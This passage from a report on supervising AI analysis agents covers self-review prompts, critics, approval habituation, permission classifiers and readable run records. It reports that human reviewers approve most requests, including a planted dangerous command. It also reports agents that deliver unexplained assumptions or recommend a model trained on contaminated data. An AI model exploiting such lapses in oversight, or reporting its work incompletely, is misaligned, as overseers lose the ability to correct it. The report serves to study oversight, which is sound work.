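Sun and colleagues also added reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before Codex carries out a plan, it must check whether the plan leaves anything important undecided, such as which of two measures to maximise, and if so, ask the user. Before it reports, it checks whether it departed from the plan in a way that needs approval or disclosure, and whether the evidence supports its conclusion. The check on the conclusion starts once Codex has carried out a plan, or after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. Codex must open the relevant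 code and records before it can log a finding.

Codex reviews its own work by answering set questions, and it must provide evidence. The researchers ran each of five tasks once with the reviews and once without. In one task, a classifier trained with extra data got 90 of 120 test cases right, compared with 86 for the original. Without the reviews, Codex recommended the new version. With them, it traced the extra data, found that 8 of the 80 added examples were altered copies of test cases, told the user and kept the original.

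In another task, the plan listed accuracy and recall (the share of true cases found) as measures without ranking them. One setting raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall from 100% to 33%. With the reviews, Codex asked which measure mattered more, and the user chose accuracy. Without the reviews, Codex assumed accuracy mattered more, which matched the user's choice, but it explained the assumption only after delivering the result.

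Sun and colleagues report that Codex identified and disclosed the key issue in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them. The count of zero is slightly harsh, because one run without the reviews did explain its assumption. The researchers also adapted the tasks from known failures of the kinds that the reviews look for, and ran each version only once. They do not report how long the reviews took or how often the reviews would interrupt a user unnecessarily. The scores from the 300 software cases come from separate critics, so they don't measure how well this arrangement works.

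The five cases are still worth comparing with Sabharwal and colleagues' finding that self-reflection achieved almost nothing. An agent asked only to reflect doesn't know where to look, but one asked "Does any added data come from the test set?" has a particular file to check. Specific questions may make self-review work, though nobody has yet compared the two kinds of prompt on the same tasks.

### What a critic costs and what it cannot see

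Reading a finished report once takes little compute compared with producing it. Most of the added compute goes to the revisions that follow, especially when the system repeats its research each time. In Sabharwal and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's third report used about 4 million input tokens (the units in which models read text), or 1.58 times as many as its first. Together, those two reports used about 2.6 times as many input tokens as the first alone, not counting the second report or the feedback. Each round also delays the result, since the agent cannot revise until the critic has finished.

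None of these studies measured how much time a critic saves the delegator. The saving is surely largest for mechanical checks. Tracing every figure for nine stores back to the accounts might take a manager an afternoon, but if a verifier does it, she needs to look only at the figures that fail the check. For questions of purpose, the saving depends on how many of the critic's objections are worth reading.

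A critic can't catch some failures because only the manager knows the necessary fact. Perhaps she knows that Store A's landlord wants 40,000 pounds more, that a new road will soon pass the store, or that the chain has promised the council to keep a shop in the town. A critic given the decision, the accounts and the report would approve the recommendation to renew Store A, and would be right to do so on that information. Adding more critics with the same information would not help.

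A critic can still show the manager where such a fact would matter. In response to the last request in the sample instructions, it might point out that the recommendation for Store A depends on the new rent, which isn't in any of the files. She has the letter on her desk and can check the rent in a minute.

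## Weighing the costs and choosing a combination

If the manager used every design described so far, she would write a full brief, answer questions, approve a plan, review the work at several checkpoints and read a critic's objections. That may be reasonable for an analysis of nine leases, but for a weekly sales summary, overseeing the agent would take her longer than writing the summary herself.

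### What oversight costs

Oversight has five costs, and a design that lowers one often raises another.

- The delegator's minutes. These are usually the scarcest. For Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, 12 researchers who regularly use agents estimated how long they needed to make sense of a run. Their answers ranged from 30 minutes to more than two hours. One ran agents for 5 to 30 minutes at a time and then needed 30 minutes to an hour to understand the output.
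- Waiting. This matters mainly when a deadline is near.
- Computing. This is often the smallest cost for a single analysis. Letting the agent ask questions, for example, added little for most models in Feng and colleagues' benchmark.
- Interrupted attention. A one-minute question takes more than a minute, because the manager has to recall the analysis, answer, and find her place in whatever she was doing before.
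- Work the agent could have done alone. If the agent stops at six in the evening and the manager replies at nine the next morning, one small question has cost 15 hours of its time. A reply deadline like the one in the lease brief removes most of this cost.

### How much autonomy people grant

Most of the large-scale data on how people supervise agents comes from the companies that sell them, and mainly concerns software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work from the moment it starts until it finishes, asks something or gets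 interrupted.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every action and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an agent that needs no approvals also does more in each turn, so the user has more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been more trusting from the start.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% because the user's requirements had changed. Some of the missing context could presumably have gone into the brief.

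The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People have since delegated larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex by company staff and outside academics, used a model to estimate how long requests would take a person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

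About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two Codex agents at once during the week studied. Within OpenAI, 28.6% had at least five running at some point. Someone running five agents can't watch any of them closely, so planned pauses will be more useful than the ability to interrupt.

People also delegate execution more than planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

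This division makes sense, but it is risky in an analysis because an important choice can look like a detail of execution. In the lease analysis, for example, choosing which column of the accounts to use seems like a job for the agent, but it determines which store closes.

None of this shows how much autonomy people should grant agents. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and interviews showed that scrutiny varied with risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. It makes sense to review riskier work more closely, but not to review less when time is short, because a rushed analysis is no more likely to be right.

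### When approval becomes a habit

An approval step works only if the person would notice a reason to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it secretly included one request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through each coding session. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

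An automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature it was about to turn on by default. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the number of requests that came before the dangerous one, so the testers who had already seen 50 may have been those who clicked through requests fastest. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation wears people out, but wants independent evidence for Anthropic's separate claim that the classifier resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

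Habits can also form over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of the reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months, so these reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

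Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation for the fall in comments. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the code would still inspect it as closely. But many review comments point out faults, so better code would also draw fewer comments. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Without one, we can't tell whether the fall reflects habit or justified trust.

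Poorly worded approval requests probably make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

In the lease analysis, "Approve step 14?" would tell the manager just as little.

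People seem to look harder at plans than at permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. A rejection suggests that the user read the plan, though it doesn't prove that the plan was bad. In He and colleagues' experiment, however, most participants trusted flawed plans. This may be partly because they were working on invented tasks, while Claude Code users are planning their own work.

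It therefore makes sense to let software screen routine actions so the manager can focus on a few choices that depend on what she knows. A permission classifier can stop the agent from deleting the accounts, but it doesn't check whether reported profit is the right measure.

Watching an agent continuously is a demanding alternative. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

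### Making the record readable

Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell what an agent did. All 12 researchers interviewed for Atlas had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found an error in how it had carried out the work.

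Atlas displays a finished run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, which it postponed, and which it ruled out and why. The user can arrange the papers, experiments and findings in six ways, including a table and a timeline, and trace each item back to the decision that produced it.

Suh and colleagues tested Atlas with 14 researchers, who each supplied two research questions. The agent worked alone on each question for an average of 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, most of them papers it had found. Participants then spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and the other in a chat window with a file viewer. Their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without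 it, on a 20-point scale.

Users could read the full record in the chat window, including the directions the agent had ruled out, so layout probably accounts for much of the difference. One participant said the ordinary version made them scroll through so much material that it felt like "productive procrastination".

The study can't show whether Atlas saves time, because the time limit was the same for both versions. It also didn't measure whether people found more errors, which is an important gap. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A manager who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may check less than she should.

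One example from a week-long trial of Atlas with six people is encouraging. A participant had thought from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

A manager without such a tool can ask for a short list of decisions with the report. Each entry should give the choice, the main alternative, the reason and the recommendations it affects. For example: "Head-office overhead: left out because it continues after a closure. Including it would change the recommendation for Store A from renew to let lapse." The agent may omit a choice it didn't recognise as one, so the list makes the record easier to search but can't replace it.

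### Few direct comparisons

Few studies compare two or more of these designs on the same tasks. None appears to have tested a stated objective, plan review, checkpoints and a critic on the same long analyses while measuring how much time the delegator spent.

The experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to testing combinations, because it compared user involvement in planning, in execution, in both and in neither. No form of involvement clearly beat leaving the agent alone. A small test by Feng and colleagues compared only different times for asking questions.

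*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also summarises a study in which Chaoran Chen and colleagues compared several ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them. If that applies to analysis, writing a better brief to prevent problems may help more than giving the manager another chance to catch them.

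Gains from separate studies can't be used to rank these methods, because each study scores reports differently. A useful comparison would also measure more than the quality of the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how demanding it is and whether the work recovers.

### When a plan review pays for itself

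Without such comparisons, a delegator can still estimate whether a particular check is worthwhile. Suppose a plan review takes *c* minutes and catches a share *d* of misreadings, and each misreading would otherwise cost *R* minutes of rework. If misreadings occur in a share *p* of runs, the review saves time when

*p* × *d* × *R* > *c*

For the lease analysis, suppose the review takes ten minutes and catches 70% of misreadings, each of which would otherwise waste 240 minutes. The break-even rate is 10 ÷ (0.7 × 240), so the review saves time on average if misreadings occur in more than about 6% of runs.

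All these figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Change to the example | Break-even rate of misreadings |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| The review also spoils 2% of sound plans, at 240 minutes each | 9% |
| An earlier check has already removed 70% of misreadings | 20% |
| The review catches only 20% of misreadings | 21% |
| Only 30 of the 240 minutes are the manager's, and the agent's time is free | 48% |

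The third row is a reason not to add checks indefinitely. A second review aimed at the same problem has less left to catch, and it catches even less if it tends to miss the same things as the first.

A rate above 6% is plausible for a new brief that leaves something important unspecified, because the agents in *Ambig-DS* chose the wrong target far more often than that when they couldn't ask questions.

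The calculation holds only if somebody notices the misreading in time to redo the work. If nobody does, the chain may close Store A instead of Store B. Closing A would lose 30,000 pounds a year and closing B would gain 50,000, so the mistake would cost 80,000 pounds a year. If the manager's time is worth 60 pounds an hour, a ten-minute review costs 10 pounds and pays for itself if it prevents this mistake once in 8,000 runs. The cost of the review therefore hardly matters, and she should choose whichever checks are most likely to catch the mistake.

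### Choosing the checks

Four questions narrow the choice.

1. Which cause of failure is likeliest? In a new and loosely worded request, it is probably a fact the delegator left out or an inference the agent will miss. A very long run is more likely to lose the goal, and a chain of dependent calculations is more exposed to an early error.
2. Does the missing fact lie with the delegator or in the material? If only the manager knows it, she has to supply it. If it is in the accounts, the agent should read them before it plans, and a critic can look for what it missed.
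3. How late could an error still be repaired cheaply? If the agent can redo everything in ten minutes, one check at the end may be enough. If a later step commits money or sends a letter, the check has to come first.
4. Can the delegator judge the intermediate work? If not, her approval adds little, and she needs a specialist, a verifier or a test case with a known answer.

The table matches the designs to the four causes. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and the minutes are guesses for the lease analysis.

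| Design | Fact only the delegator knows | Inference the agent misses | Lost goal | Early error | Delegator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | Good | Some help | Some help | None | 15 minutes |
| Questions and stated assumptions | Good, if the agent notices the gap | Some help | Little | None | 10 minutes |
| Plan review | Some help | Good, if the plan shows the choice | Some help | Little | 10 minutes |
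| Checkpoint | Some help | Some help | Good | Good, if the error is visible | 10 minutes each |
| Critic that knows the decision | Can only point to the gap | Good | Good | Some help | 10 minutes for its objections |
| Verifier | None | None | None | Good | 5 minutes for failed checks |

### A report that repeats every month

Suppose the agent produces a monthly report on sales and waste at each store. Once the first few reports have made clear what the manager wants, the most likely problem is a change in the data, such as a renamed column or a store that has closed. Errors are easy to fix if somebody finds them before the report goes out, and the manager knows enough to judge the figures.

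She should review the plan for the first few reports, then save the brief and the approved plan as reusable instructions. Codex calls these skills, and they can also include software. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between 1 March and 11 June 2026, though these figures include skills that come with the product.

After that, a program can check that every store appears, that the totals match the accounts and that no figure has moved by more than, say, 20% without an explanation. The manager reads the exceptions. A short run of good reports does not justify dropping these checks. If one report in 17 went wrong at random, 50 correct reports in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

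Saved instructions also reflect the purpose they were written for, which may be out of date, so every few months, and whenever the decision changes, the manager should ask what people use the report for and whether it still measures the right thing. She could also occasionally put a known error into a copy of the data to see whether the program or the person reading the report catches it.

### A single decision with high stakes

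The lease decision is the opposite case because it is new, so omissions and missed inferences are both likely. The manager knows some of the missing facts, and others are in the accounts. The agent can easily revise its analysis until the committee meets, but the chain may not be able to get a store back once its lease has lapsed. The manager can judge most of the intermediate work because she knows the stores.

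She has good reason to use every design in the table. With two checkpoints, one after the agent assembles the data and one after the first results, the total is about 70 minutes. Between checkpoints, the agent can work without asking permission, as long as it has read-only access to the accounts and cannot contact landlords.

If she has only half an hour, she should keep the stated objective, the plan review and the verifier. Together they take 30 minutes and cover the leases she forgot to mention, the treatment of overhead and the swapped figures. She would lose the best chance of noticing Store B's roof bill, so the plan should include the stopping condition for unusual costs.

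### A subject the delegator does not know

Now suppose the manager has to decide whether to replace the refrigeration in 20 stores but knows nothing about refrigeration. She can state the decision, the budget and how long a store can stay closed. She can't tell whether the agent has estimated a cooling load correctly, and she may not notice a serious mistake in its plan.

In the coding sessions Anthropic studied, users who appeared to be novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. These figures compare similar kinds of work, but a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who asks for tests will seem more expert and will also leave more evidence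 of success, so part of the gap may come from how expertise and success were measured.

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so it may be worth the manager's time to learn the basics before she delegates. She could, for example, ask the agent to explain the main options and what usually goes wrong with each. For the plan review, she should ask a refrigeration engineer to spend half an hour on the method and assumptions, while she checks only that the plan answers her question.

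A verifier can compare the technical claims with the manufacturers' documents, and a critic from another developer may catch some of the agent's mistakes. The manager can also have the agent analyse a store for which an engineer has already made a recommendation, without showing it the answer. If the two recommendations differ, she should ask the engineer why before she relies on the agent's recommendations for the other 19. If she can't get an engineer, she can replace the equipment in one store first and check whether the running costs match the agent's forecast.
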